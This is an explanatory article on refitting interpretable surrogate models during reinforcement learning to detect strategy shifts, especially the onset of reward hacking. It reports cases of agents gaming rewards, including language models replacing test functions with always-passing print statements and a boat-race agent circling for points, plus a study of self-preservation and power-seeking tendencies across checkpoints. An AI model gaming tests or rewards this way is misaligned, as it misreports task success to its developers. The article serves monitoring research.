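# Tracking how an agent's strategy changes during training with repeatedly refitted interpretable models

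## Policies, surrogates and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that write code. The result is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to read, so researchers often fit a second, simpler model to the agent's behaviour and read that instead. Most fit it once, after training ends, but some refit it repeatedly during training, hoping to see the agent's strategy change and, above all, to see when it begins to exploit a flaw in the scoring.

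### The learning loop

At each moment the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment returns a number, the reward, along with a new state, and the cycle repeats. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. In the video game Pong the state is the last few frames of the screen and the action moves a paddle. For a language model the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next piece of text. One recorded attempt at a task is a rollout. Training looks for the policy whose rollouts have the highest return on average. The return adds up the rewards of a rollout, with later ones counting for less:

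$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the weight on later rewards shrinks.

The learning itself happens in the update. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives its update rule as

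$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right).$$

Each experience moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the best estimate for the next state, s′. Many language-model experiments instead use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each prompt several times, and the algorithm makes the attempts that earn more than the group's average reward more likely.

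Neither method accounts for how the agent obtained its reward. An update strengthens whatever preceded a high score, and after enough updates the network may act on quite different cues at step 100,000 than at step 1,000. The training data also change, because the state distribution (how often each situation occurs) depends on the policy. For example, an agent that has learned to survive the first ten seconds of a game starts to learn from situations in the eleventh that it never reached before. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a simple example in which an agent learning the shortest path across a grid moves in one qualitatively consistent way for long stretches, then switches fairly quickly to another.

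To compare such stretches, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at particular steps. (A "step" varies a great deal in size. For a small control agent it can be a single move, whereas in a language-model run it usually means one update on a whole batch of rollouts, and an entire run may have only a few dozen.)

### What the reward curve leaves out

Researchers usually track training by plotting average reward against steps. The plot shows how well the agent scores, but two agents can score equally well by following different rules.

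The best-known demonstration uses Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that act on a list of the objects on the screen and the distances between them, then converted the part that chooses actions into a decision tree. The tree for a high-scoring Pong agent depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height and the ball's have a correlation above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent's score collapsed to the level of random play. The scores of ordinary deep networks trained on Pong collapsed too, even though standard heat maps of "important" pixels had highlighted the ball along with both paddles. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning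 Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later ran agents on simplified versions of 17 Atari games and found that performance dropped for every type of agent they tried. They describe the agents as choosing "the right actions for the wrong reasons".

The Pong agent wins the game it was meant to win. Reward hacking is worse, because the agent earns high measured reward in a way that fails the task the designers intended. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking in language models, uses the term in much the same sense. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of output y for prompt x, and r̃(x, y) the score used in training. Hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that maximise r̃ while degrading r\*. This definition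 is somewhat stricter because it requires a loss of true value. A model that could never have solved a problem loses little true value by faking the answer, so the fake may count as hacking only under the looser definition.

The standard game example of reward hacking is the boat race CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The agent scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race.

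In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two language models, with three and four billion parameters, on programming problems. A rollout earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could edit the test function but were not prompted to. A model could therefore earn the 3 points either by solving the problem or by replacing the tests with print statements that always succeed. Wu and Tang present this as a deliberate stress test and do not suggest that real coding systems usually let models edit their tests.

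For roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests but added checks that the model's own code failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly made honest attempts, few of which succeeded because the problems were hard for models of this size. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting tests, now with the print statements, and hacking dominated the rest of the run. The same sequence appeared with five random seeds for both models. Most attempts before step 25 failed, whether legitimate or not, so the reward curve did not show the switch between two nearly opposite strategies. A model learning to program would also have produced the rise in reward that followed.

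A strategy shift is a lasting change in what a policy's actions depend on or aim at. The onset of reward hacking is one example, but many others are harmless or are improvements in the agent's performance.

### Surrogates and fidelity

A surrogate is a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate or describe a policy. In the narrow sense that Saulières uses, a surrogate imitates the policy by outputting an action for a given state, and the fit is good if that action matches the policy's. To build one, researchers run the policy, record each state and the action chosen there, and train the simple model to predict the action from the state. Concurrent refitting repeats this at intervals while the policy is still changing.

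The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of states on which surrogate and policy choose the same action. With π̂ for the surrogate and d^π for the policy's own state distribution,

$$F(\hat{\pi}, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\}\right].$$

The term in brackets is 1 when the surrogate and the policy agree and 0 when they differ. Researchers estimate the average from recorded rollouts. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) estimated it over 1,000 episodes per game. The subscript matters because a surrogate can agree with the policy in the situations the policy encounters and still be wrong everywhere else.

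Fidelity also weighs every state equally, although some states matter more than others. In a simulated moon landing, Qian and colleagues fitted two surrogates to the same agent. A decision tree matched the agent on 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return when flying the lander itself. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, matched on only 73% of states but earned 198.4% of the agent's return. High fidelity is therefore some evidence that a surrogate describes the policy, but the strength of that evidence has to be assessed separately.

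### Kinds of surrogate

Decision trees are the most common imitators. A tree applies a chain of yes-or-no tests to the state and ends in an action. In the tree for Delfosse and colleagues' skiing agent, one branch leads to a right turn if the nearest left flag is more than 15 pixels away. Trees can help distinguish strategies that produce the same behavior. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated rescue engineer who heads east from a given square. The engineer would make that move whether it prioritized exploring or clearing rubble. The path through the explorer's tree mostly tests which rooms remain unexplored, while the path through the other tree tests where the rubble is.

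Formulas do the same job with arithmetic. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for MountainCar, a task in which a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley. With x for position and v for velocity, the formula computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
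- coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the valley floor, at x = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.03 gets scores of about −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it pushes right. At the opposite velocity, the scores are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. The rule is to push in the direction the car is already moving. If a formula fitted at an earlier checkpoint had put little weight on v, comparing the two formulas would show that the agent had since learned to use velocity.

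How readable a tree is also depends on its inputs. Qian and colleagues' tree for Ms. Pac-Man is small, but it splits on whether "feature 13" is at most 0.81, and feature 13 is the output of another neural network. Readability is much harder to achieve for language models, because the states are long texts and the actions are tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Qian and colleagues list language models as future work. Most of the language-model evidence therefore comes from tools that describe a policy without imitating it.

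One such tool is a linear probe, which identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they expressed, say, taking an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in internal activity over 60 pairs to get a direction **d**, then measured how far each rollout's activity h pointed along it with the dot product h · d. The "shortcut" score rose with the rate of hacking over the run. It separates hacking rollouts from the rest very well, but it cannot predict what code the model will write next.

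Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a large language model to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. They then ran its transcripts through a different model and used a sparse autoencoder to split that model's internal activity into many features, which are often interpretable and only a few of which are active at once. Features whose activity rose or fell over training became candidate descriptions of what had changed. One cluster of features tracked the agent's growing habit of speaking as Napoleon. Another feature picked up duplicate messages, which is consistent with the agent's reward of 0.02 points for each message sent. These features describe only the text the agent produced, because the autoencoder was not applied to the agent's own network.

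Reconstructed reward functions are harder to classify. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses responses from a model before and after training on human feedback. It trains a scoring network to identify the one response from the feedback-trained model among several from the earlier model. The score approximates the logarithm of the factor by which training changed a response's probability, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the score into interpretable parts. The reconstructed reward describes what training appears to have favoured, but it doesn't choose actions. It can still be used to train an imitator. New models that Beigi and colleagues trained on it were nearly level with the feedback-trained models in head-to-head comparisons.

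Fidelity, as defined above, applies to trees and formulas because they output actions. Probes, transcript features and reconstructed rewards need other checks, such as how well they separate known hacking from honest work.

### Whether, when, and in time

Claims about detecting a strategy shift tend to conflate whether a shift happened, when it happened, and whether anyone could have acted on it in time.

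Two checkpoints can be enough to show whether an agent's strategy changed, without fitting a surrogate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares models before training, after fine-tuning on examples and after reinforcement learning. On a standard set of programming problems, one coding model's reward-hacking rate rose from 0.04 at the start to 0.41 at the end.

Dating the change requires more checkpoints and a choice of which behaviour to date. Onset here means the first training step at which a behaviour passes a stated rate, such as half of rollouts. In Wu and Tang's runs, attempts to rewrite the tests were frequent from the first step, but successful rewriting became dominant only after about step 25. The measured onset would therefore differ greatly depending on whether a monitor (any check that flags unwanted behaviour during training) counted attempts or successes.

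Acting in time is the most demanding of the three, and dating a change afterwards does not show that anyone could have acted on it during training. Yan and colleagues compared a Diplomacy run that improved with one that stalled. The two runs had similar rewards until step 9, but a feature tied to correctly ending a game phase began to differ between them at step 6. Three steps' notice would be useful in a 25-step run that cost about $30,000. But the researchers found the signal by comparing the runs after both had finished, and they leave monitoring and intervening on live training to future work. An engineer watching only the failing run would have seen the feature stay flat and had no particular reason to worry.

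Researchers also disagree about what to examine. Some favour following the whole run, arguing that the order and timing of shifts provide information that is missing from the final policy. Others would examine only the trained policy, since that is what people will use and auditors can take as long as they need with a fixed model. A third group would check outputs directly, for instance by looking for edited test files, without modelling the policy. Wang and colleagues' survey similarly divides detection methods into monitoring during training, safeguards while a model is in use, and audits of a frozen model. These categories match the three positions only loosely, because an output check can run at any of those stages, including at every step of training, where it is a direct alternative to a refitted surrogate.

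## How a surrogate is refitted while an agent trains

Refitting a surrogate during training is harder than fitting one once to a finished agent, because old records go out of date as the policy changes and each new surrogate must be compared with the earlier ones to show what changed.

### One round of refitting

A round has six steps:

1. Choose the interval, such as every ten episodes or every thousand updates. A strategy that appears and disappears between two fits leaves no trace, but frequent fits cost more computing time.
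2. Collect recent states, either from the rollouts that training has just produced or by running the current policy separately. Set some whole rollouts aside for testing, because neighbouring states within a rollout are often near-duplicates.
3. Label each state with the current policy's preferred action, or with its probability for every action.
4. Fit the surrogate to the labelled states.
5. Measure fidelity on the rollouts set aside.
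6. Run the earlier surrogates on those same rollouts and count how often they match the current policy.

The choice of label affects how early a change becomes visible. Suppose an agent has two actions and its probability of turning left falls from 0.9 to 0.6 over several checkpoints. A surrogate fitted to the agent's preferred actions stays the same, because left is still preferred, while one fitted to the probabilities shows the drop. The label also has to suit the model. Qian and colleagues used linear regression to predict the number of the action and rounded the result. This treats action 7 as halfway between actions 6 and 8, though the numbering has no such useful meaning. In the Atari game RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, the surrogate achieved essentially none of the original agent's return.

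It also makes sense to compare fidelity with the score of a dummy surrogate that always picks the most common action. One of the training algorithms that Qian and colleagues tried produced Atari agents that took a single action throughout, so every surrogate matched them perfectly and the match was uninformative. Policies can also get stuck like this partway through training.

The sixth step yields cross-checkpoint agreement, the share of states on which a surrogate fitted at one checkpoint matches the policy of another. With π̂ᵢ for the surrogate from checkpoint i and πⱼ for the policy at a later checkpoint j,

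$$C_{i \to j} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_j}}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}_i(s) = \pi_j(s)\}\right].$$

If i and j are the same checkpoint, this is ordinary fidelity. The useful comparison is between the old surrogate's agreement with the new policy and the new surrogate's fidelity to it. If the two are close and high, the old description still works. If the old surrogate does much worse, the new one has captured something different. If both do badly, neither describes the policy well. (Two fits to an unchanged policy can also differ a little, because fitting is itself noisy.)

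### Which states to use

A surrogate fitted only to states from the policy's own rollouts can fail badly when it has to act for itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε on the states its teacher visits. Its first mistake may take it to a state the teacher never visits, where it has no examples to follow, so it makes more mistakes and drifts further away. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, whereas the expected number would be one if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes.

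Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts with an imitator fitted to the teacher's rollouts. The imitator then acts, and for every state it reaches, the teacher supplies the action the teacher would have taken. The engineer adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new imitator to all of them, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the engineer keeps the imitator that does best on validation data. The bound now grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the teacher can recover from a wrong action with limited added loss.

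DAgger's extra states are useful even when a surrogate only monitors the agent, so its errors don't compound. They tend to lie just off the policy's usual path, and the policy may well start visiting some of them by the next checkpoint. They can also show the difference between two rules that agree on every state the policy normally visits. Fidelity should still be measured on the policy's own states, or the figure will partly reflect situations the agent never meets.

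Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees in an algorithm called VIPER. It samples each state in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where V(s) is the return the teacher expects from state s and the second term is the return after the worst available action. A state where any action will do gets little weight, and one where a single error loses the game gets a lot. VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's, and trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes played perfectly on a version of Pong that supplies the positions of objects instead of pixels. The weighting addresses the weakness of plain fidelity in Qian and colleagues' moon lander, where the surrogate that matched more states flew far worse.

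Another option is to test every surrogate on one fixed set of states. This makes the results easier to compare, because they can't change just because the agent encounters different states. But a set collected early in training will lack the states that a later strategy leads to, and a set spread evenly over all possible states will consist mostly of ones the agent rarely visits. It seems best to report results on both the fixed set and the states the current policy visits, with the latter as the main measure.

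### Old data and a changing teacher

DAgger keeps all its past data, which is sensible as long as the teacher stays the same. Bastani and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy and its Q-function are "not time-varying". During training, both change constantly, so a label from 500 episodes ago may record an action that the current policy would no longer take.

Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, worked out how much this costs. Write ψᵢ for the teacher at round i and ψ_N for the teacher at the last round. They measure the imitator's regret, which is its accumulated error minus that of the best single imitator in hindsight, and show that

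$$\text{Regret}(\psi_N) \le \text{Regret}(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N) + 4\delta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \psi_N(s_t^i) - \psi_i(s_t^i) \rVert\right].$$

The left side measures the imitator against the last teacher's labels. The first term on the right measures it against the labels it actually received. The final term is a penalty that adds up how far those old labels are from the last teacher's, scaled by δ, the greatest possible distance between two actions. If the teacher stops changing much, the average penalty per round shrinks towards zero. If the teacher has just reversed its strategy, nearly every earlier label adds to the penalty, which makes reversals hard to detect. The proof requires smooth imitators and well-behaved loss functions, so it doesn't cover decision trees, but stale labels cause the same problem for them.

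The simplest fix is a sliding window that keeps only the most recent episodes, say the last 50. A short window follows the current policy closely but contains few examples of rare situations. A long window mixes data from several policies, so a tree fitted to it may not match any policy the agent actually had.

Relabelling avoids part of this trade-off. The policy is a program, so an engineer can keep the old states and run the current policy on them to replace the old labels. The labels are then current, though the mix of states may still be out of date. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) uses a version of this for robots that learn from a human teacher's corrections, with later checkpoints supplying actions for old states that the teacher never labelled. At round 20, for example, the fifth rollout gets its labels from the policies of rounds 6 to 20. The method accepts the latest policy's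 label only if enough of the later checkpoints agree, on the reasoning that agreement suggests a reliable label. That filter suits robot training, but it would be a mistake in a monitor because it discards the states on which successive checkpoints disagree, which are where the strategy may have changed.

Each surrogate can be fitted from scratch or made by updating the last one. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for building rule-based surrogates, adds new data in rounds and extends the previous tree by one level each time, which saves work and keeps a new round from making the surrogate worse. Successive trees share their upper branches, so they are easy to compare, but shifts in strategy are harder to detect because the first test, which affects every decision below it, never changes. If an agent stopped using its speed to choose actions, a tree that began by testing speed would still do so. A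 tree fitted from scratch avoids this problem, but it may swap one test for another that works equally well, and so look different when the policy has hardly changed. Comparing the trees' predictions, as cross-checkpoint agreement does, is therefore safer than comparing their branches by eye.

### An invented example

In this example, an agent moves on a grid with five columns and four rows. It starts in the bottom left corner and has 42 moves. Reaching the goal in the top right corner earns 10 points and ends the episode. A bonus tile in the bottom right corner gives 1 point each time the agent steps onto it and reappears as soon as the agent steps off. An engineer fits a decision tree at each of three checkpoints, A, B and C. Each tree takes only the agent's column and row as inputs and has a maximum depth of 2, so it applies at most two tests before choosing a move.

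At checkpoint A, the tree has one rule: go right until column 5, then go up. The agent collects one bonus along the bottom row and reaches the goal, scoring 11 points. The tree's fidelity is 0.96, and the mismatches are a few exploratory moves.

At checkpoint B, the refitted tree still predicts a move right in columns 1 to 4. In column 5, it predicts a move left if the agent is in the bottom row and down otherwise. The agent now steps on and off the bonus tile until time runs out. It earns 20 points and never reaches the goal, which is reward hacking if the designers wanted it to get there. The refitted tree's fidelity is 0.95.

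Tree A matches policy B on only 0.55 of states. Ignoring stray moves, the agent takes four steps right to reach the tile, and tree A predicts all of them. In the remaining 38 moves, the agent steps off the tile 19 times and back onto it 19 times. Tree A correctly predicts the steps back, because it also moves right in column 4, but it gets every step off the tile wrong. That makes 23 correct predictions out of 42.

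By checkpoint C the stray moves have stopped and the agent has found a better plan. It collects bonuses until four moves remain, then walks up to the goal, for a total of 28 points. It also leaves the tile differently, stepping left the first eleven times and up the next six, before its final walk. Tree B matches this policy on 0.78 of states (32 of 41), and a newly fitted tree matches it on only 0.80 (33 of 41).

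| Checkpoint | Points per episode | Fidelity of the new tree | Agreement of the previous tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.96 | – |
| B | 20 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| C | 28 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Between A and B, agreement drops sharply while fidelity stays high, because the strategy has shifted and the new tree describes the new strategy. At C, the old and new trees fit the policy about equally badly, because the agent's choice on the bonus tile now depends on how many moves remain. A tree that uses only column and row cannot represent that at any depth.

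Tree C is easy to misread. It differs from tree B only in having a rule to go up from the third row, so an engineer who ignored the fidelity figure would probably conclude that the agent was still only collecting bonuses. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes a related point about extracted trees in general, that a tree performs poorly where it approximates the original policy poorly. Here the engineer would have to either refit the tree with more depth and the number of remaining moves as an added input, or watch some rollouts.

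The choice of states matters even in a grid this small. If the reference set contained each of the 19 non-goal squares once, trees A and B would agree on all 16 squares in the first four columns. Their agreement would be 0.84 instead of 0.55, even though the agent had abandoned its goal.

### S-REINFORCE: formulas fitted during training

*S-REINFORCE* (Dutta, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits a surrogate of this kind while the agent is still learning. A neural network learns by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the discounted reward that follows them. Meanwhile, a second program searches for formulas that compute the network's action probabilities from the state.

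The search uses genetic programming, which starts with a population of random formulas, favours those that fit the data best, and creates new ones by swapping parts between them or changing parts at random. For CartPole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, the population had 2,000 formulas, which could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, reciprocals and cosines. The first fit took place at episode 400, and another followed every 10 episodes until training ended at episode 2,000, for a total of 161 fits per run. Each fit used only the states and action probabilities from the preceding rollout, a sliding window one episode long.

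The formulas also took part in training. At every tenth episode between 500 and 1,800, the agent drew its actions from the current formula instead of the network. The network still had to learn from those actions, so the algorithm corrected for their different origin by importance sampling, which multiplies each term in the update by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)}.$$

Each experience is weighted by the network's probability for the action divided by the formula's. If the network would have chosen an action with probability 0.6 and the formula with probability 0.3, the experience counts double. This correction works well when the two probabilities are close, but when they are far apart, some ratios become very large and the updates become erratic.

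After 2,000 episodes, the best formula for CartPole was

$$\pi(\text{left}) = 0.52 - 2\theta - 0.595\omega,$$

where θ is the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity, with the probability of pushing right making up the rest. If the pole leans right by 0.1 radians and is falling further right at 0.1 radians per second, the formula gives about a 26% chance of pushing left and 74% of pushing right. The cart therefore tends to move under the falling pole. Its position and speed do not appear in the formula at all.

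Over five random seeds, S-REINFORCE averaged 198.1 points on CartPole, compared with 188.6 for plain REINFORCE. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-part arm above a certain height, the averages were −109.9 and −161.5, though both varied a lot between seeds. On a simulated moon landing, the averages were −274.9 and −294.7, a difference well within the spread between seeds. Neither agent came close to learning the landing task, which takes plain REINFORCE about 20,000 episodes.

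Dutta and colleagues also tried a larger problem, in which a network writes out molecules one symbol at a time. It had 45 possible actions and 1,024 yes-or-no features describing the molecules, so they fitted 45 formulas. The maximum average reward was 9.5 with the formulas and 9.2 without them. The formulas printed for this task are strings of nested cosines of numbered features, and a reader would probably learn little from them.

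Dutta and colleagues show convincingly that refitting during training is feasible for small tasks, but they don't test whether it detects strategy shifts. They describe readable policy expressions as their main contribution and better rewards as a side benefit, and they print only formulas from the end of training. The 160 earlier formulas from each CartPole run could have shown, for example, when the agent began to rely on angular velocity.

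Those earlier formulas may call for caution, however, because rewards on Acrobot and the moon landing dipped noticeably after episode 500, when the formulas began to choose actions. Dutta and colleagues attribute the dips to poor fits. When a surrogate takes part in training, a poor fit changes the agent that the surrogate is meant to describe, so an engineer who only wants to observe should leave out the importance sampling.

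### Linear Model U-Trees: an online tree for a finished network

Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, continually update the same trees, one for each action, instead of fitting new ones. They adapted the U-Tree, an older method in which the tree is itself the agent and grows as it learns from reward. In their version, the trees imitate a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning. Each leaf contains a small linear formula that predicts the action's Q-value from the features of the state.

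The tree learns from data in batches. The algorithm first passes each example down the branches to its leaf, then adjusts the weights of each leaf's formula to reduce the prediction error. If the adjustment improves a leaf too little, the algorithm tries possible splits of that leaf and chooses the one that best separates high Q-values from low ones. The new leaves start with their parent's weights. Each leaf can split at most once per batch. The algorithm has no step for removing a split, and Liu and colleagues leave pruning to future work, so a tree that followed a changing agent would keep splits from strategies the agent had dropped.

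The surrogate tree was tested with two sources of data. In the "experience training" setting, it learned from states and actions recorded throughout the network's training, labelled with the finished network's Q-values. In the "active play" setting, the finished network supplied Q-values during new games, with actions that were random at first and gradually became the network's own. Experience training is not concurrent refitting, because all the labels come from the finished network. The tree can learn how the finished network values the situations that earlier versions encountered, but not what those versions would have done or why.

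The most useful result for monitoring is the gap between a tree's fidelity and how well it plays. Liu and colleagues measured fidelity as the average error in predicted Q-values, then had each tree play 100 games. The table compares their tree with M5, an established method that also puts linear formulas in the leaves but fits all the data at once. Both learned from the training history.

| Game | M5 error | M5 return | U-Tree error | U-Tree return | Network return |
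|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.183 | −178.72 | 0.467 | −154.57 | −126.43 |
| Cart Pole | 19.062 | 49.99 | 13.825 | 145.80 | 175.52 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.016 | 78.26 | 0.019 | 97.62 | 123.42 |

In Mountain Car, M5 played worse even though its error was less than half as large. The same happened in Flappy Bird, by a smaller margin. Perfect fidelity would guarantee matching play, but Liu and colleagues conclude that approximate fidelity does not. A tree can be accurate in thousands of routine states and still choose badly in a few that decide the game, such as when the pole in Cart Pole is already tipping fast.

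They attribute the difference to the age of the data. M5 weighted the whole history equally, including the early period when the agent was often in bad situations, while their own tree fitted recent examples more closely. Favouring recent data too strongly also failed, as another online method that kept adapting to the latest input scored only 42.88 on Cart Pole. Stale labels can't explain M5's poor play, because the labels all came from the finished network. An unrepresentative mix of states can do damage even when every label is up to date, so relabelling old states only partly replaces collecting new ones.

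These trees have two practical drawbacks as monitors. They needed about 5,000 examples to settle in Mountain Car and up to 30,000 in the other games, so they might lag behind a policy that changed quickly. The trees fitted to the training history also had around 600 leaves, each with its own formula, which is too many for a person to read at every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues explain the agent through a handful of selected rules and a ranking of the most influential features.

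### REVEAL-IT: an explainer of weight changes

*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trains an explainer alongside the agent. The explainer analyzes how the agent's policy network changes between updates, rather than imitating the agent's actions. The method treats the network as a graph, with artificial neurons as nodes and weights as links, and records how much each weight changed in the latest update.

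Two further networks, both designed to process graphs, learn from these records. A predictor estimates the agent's learning progress on a task, defined as

$$P(\text{task}, \pi_t) = R(\text{task}, \pi_t) - R(\text{task}, \pi_{t-1}),$$

the expected return after the update minus the return before it. An explainer then looks for the smallest part of the graph that leads the predictor to the same answer. Those weight changes count as the important ones, and the method displays them as thicker lines in a diagram of the network. The predicted progress also helps to decide which tasks the agent should practise next.

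The main test was ALFWorld, a simulated home in which an agent has to complete chores made up of smaller tasks, such as heating an egg and putting it somewhere. With REVEAL-IT choosing the practice tasks, the agent completed 80% of chores, compared with 4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 91% for humans. Separately replacing the explainer with each of two existing ones lowered the rate to 64% and 52%. Results were more mixed on six standard control tasks, each tested with three training algorithms. REVEAL-IT raised the final score in 11 of the 18 comparisons, although its agents trained for 10% to 20% fewer steps.

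The choice of practice tasks gives a rough history of what the agent was learning. Putting objects down was the most common task at first. Looking for objects and picking them up then became more frequent. These tasks later declined, presumably because the agent had mastered them, and cleaning and heating replaced them. Ao and colleagues also report that, late in training, the weights that changed most overlapped increasingly with the parts of the network that were active when the agent was tested.

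This is concurrent explanation, but it provides different information from a refitted tree. A diagram of weight changes shows where in the network learning took place, and the progress score shows how much the return improved, but neither gives a rule such as "go left on the bonus tile". The size of a weight change also doesn't determine how much behaviour changes, since a large change can leave every action the same and a small one can reverse a close decision. Reward hacking would be particularly hard to spot because progress here means higher return. In the invented grid, the update that made the agent abandon the goal for the bonus tile would have counted as progress.

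### Letting the data set the intervals

Dutta and colleagues refitted their surrogate on a fixed schedule. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, instead used the agent's behaviour to set the boundaries between training periods. Theirs is the only method described here that was designed to summarise how behaviour changes over training. It uses the agent's movements between states, so it describes where the agent goes, not which actions it picks.

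The method divides the state space into m regions by a series of simple tests, as a decision tree does, and divides training into n time windows. For each window it counts how often the agent moves from each region to each other region. It then looks for the regions and windows that maximise

$$\text{JSD} - \alpha(m-1) - \beta(n-1).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the pattern of movement is the same in every window and grows as the patterns become easier to tell apart. The other two terms penalize each extra region and window, which keeps the summary short enough to read.

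In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze with two walls. The method reduced 750 episodes to 12 regions and 10 windows. Two of its first three tests were exactly at the walls, because getting past each wall was a large part of what the agent had to learn. Many window boundaries coincided with jumps or turns in the reward curve. The summary also included temporary failures. In two periods the agent kept failing to leave the bottom left corner, and in the sixth window it often got stuck below the upper wall. The final policy did neither, so no surrogate of the finished agent would have shown these failures.

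In a second experiment, also a simulated moon landing, Bewley and colleagues had the lander act at random for 250 episodes before switching on learning for 250 more. Any shifts their method found in the random half would have been noise. All the boundaries it chose fell in the learning half, before the reward levelled off. Any refitted surrogate could be checked the same way, by freezing the policy for a while, continuing to refit, and seeing whether the surrogate still appears to show a change.

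The method needs the complete history to place the boundaries, so it can't identify when a shift happened until the run has ended. Bewley and colleagues suggest adapting it to data that arrive during training, but leave that for future work.

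## The case for following the whole training run

A network's weights determine what an agent does now, but they don't record when it started doing it, which training tasks rewarded the behaviour, or which strategies it tried and gave up. People who favour following the whole run argue that developers need this history to understand a strategy and to fix whatever produced it.

Widely used tools such as SHAP and LIME score how much each input contributed to a single decision. They can explain why an agent acted as it did at one checkpoint, but *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), which deals with agents trained for cybersecurity, argues that this kind of explanation "does not capture how preferences evolve". In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that comparing checkpoints can show an agent "undergoing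 significant shifts that may warrant further investigation".

### What the finished policy leaves out

Some behaviour rises and falls before training ends. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3 on 76 tasks that can elicit instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things like power or self-preservation because they help with almost any goal. The starting point was the model after it had learned from example answers. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, a net ten more tasks elicited the tendency. By the end of reinforcement learning, a net ten fewer did than at the start. Someone comparing only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that training had steadily reduced the behaviour, and would never suspect the preference stage of increasing it. (The benchmark is small, and one task moves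 the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so little wiggles between neighbouring checkpoints mean nothing.)

A training history can also suggest why a strategy took hold. In the coding runs that Wu and Tang studied, the models spent about 15 steps making mostly honest attempts before they settled on faking the tests. Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to hacking because honest work earned so little reward. To test this, they switched to easier problems. The four-billion-parameter model then kept working honestly, while the three-billion-parameter model, which solved fewer problems, still returned to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the honest phase got shorter and hacking took over sooner in both models. The finished models mostly hacked, so someone who examined only those models would have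 seen no sign that an honest phase had existed or that easier problems might have prolonged it.

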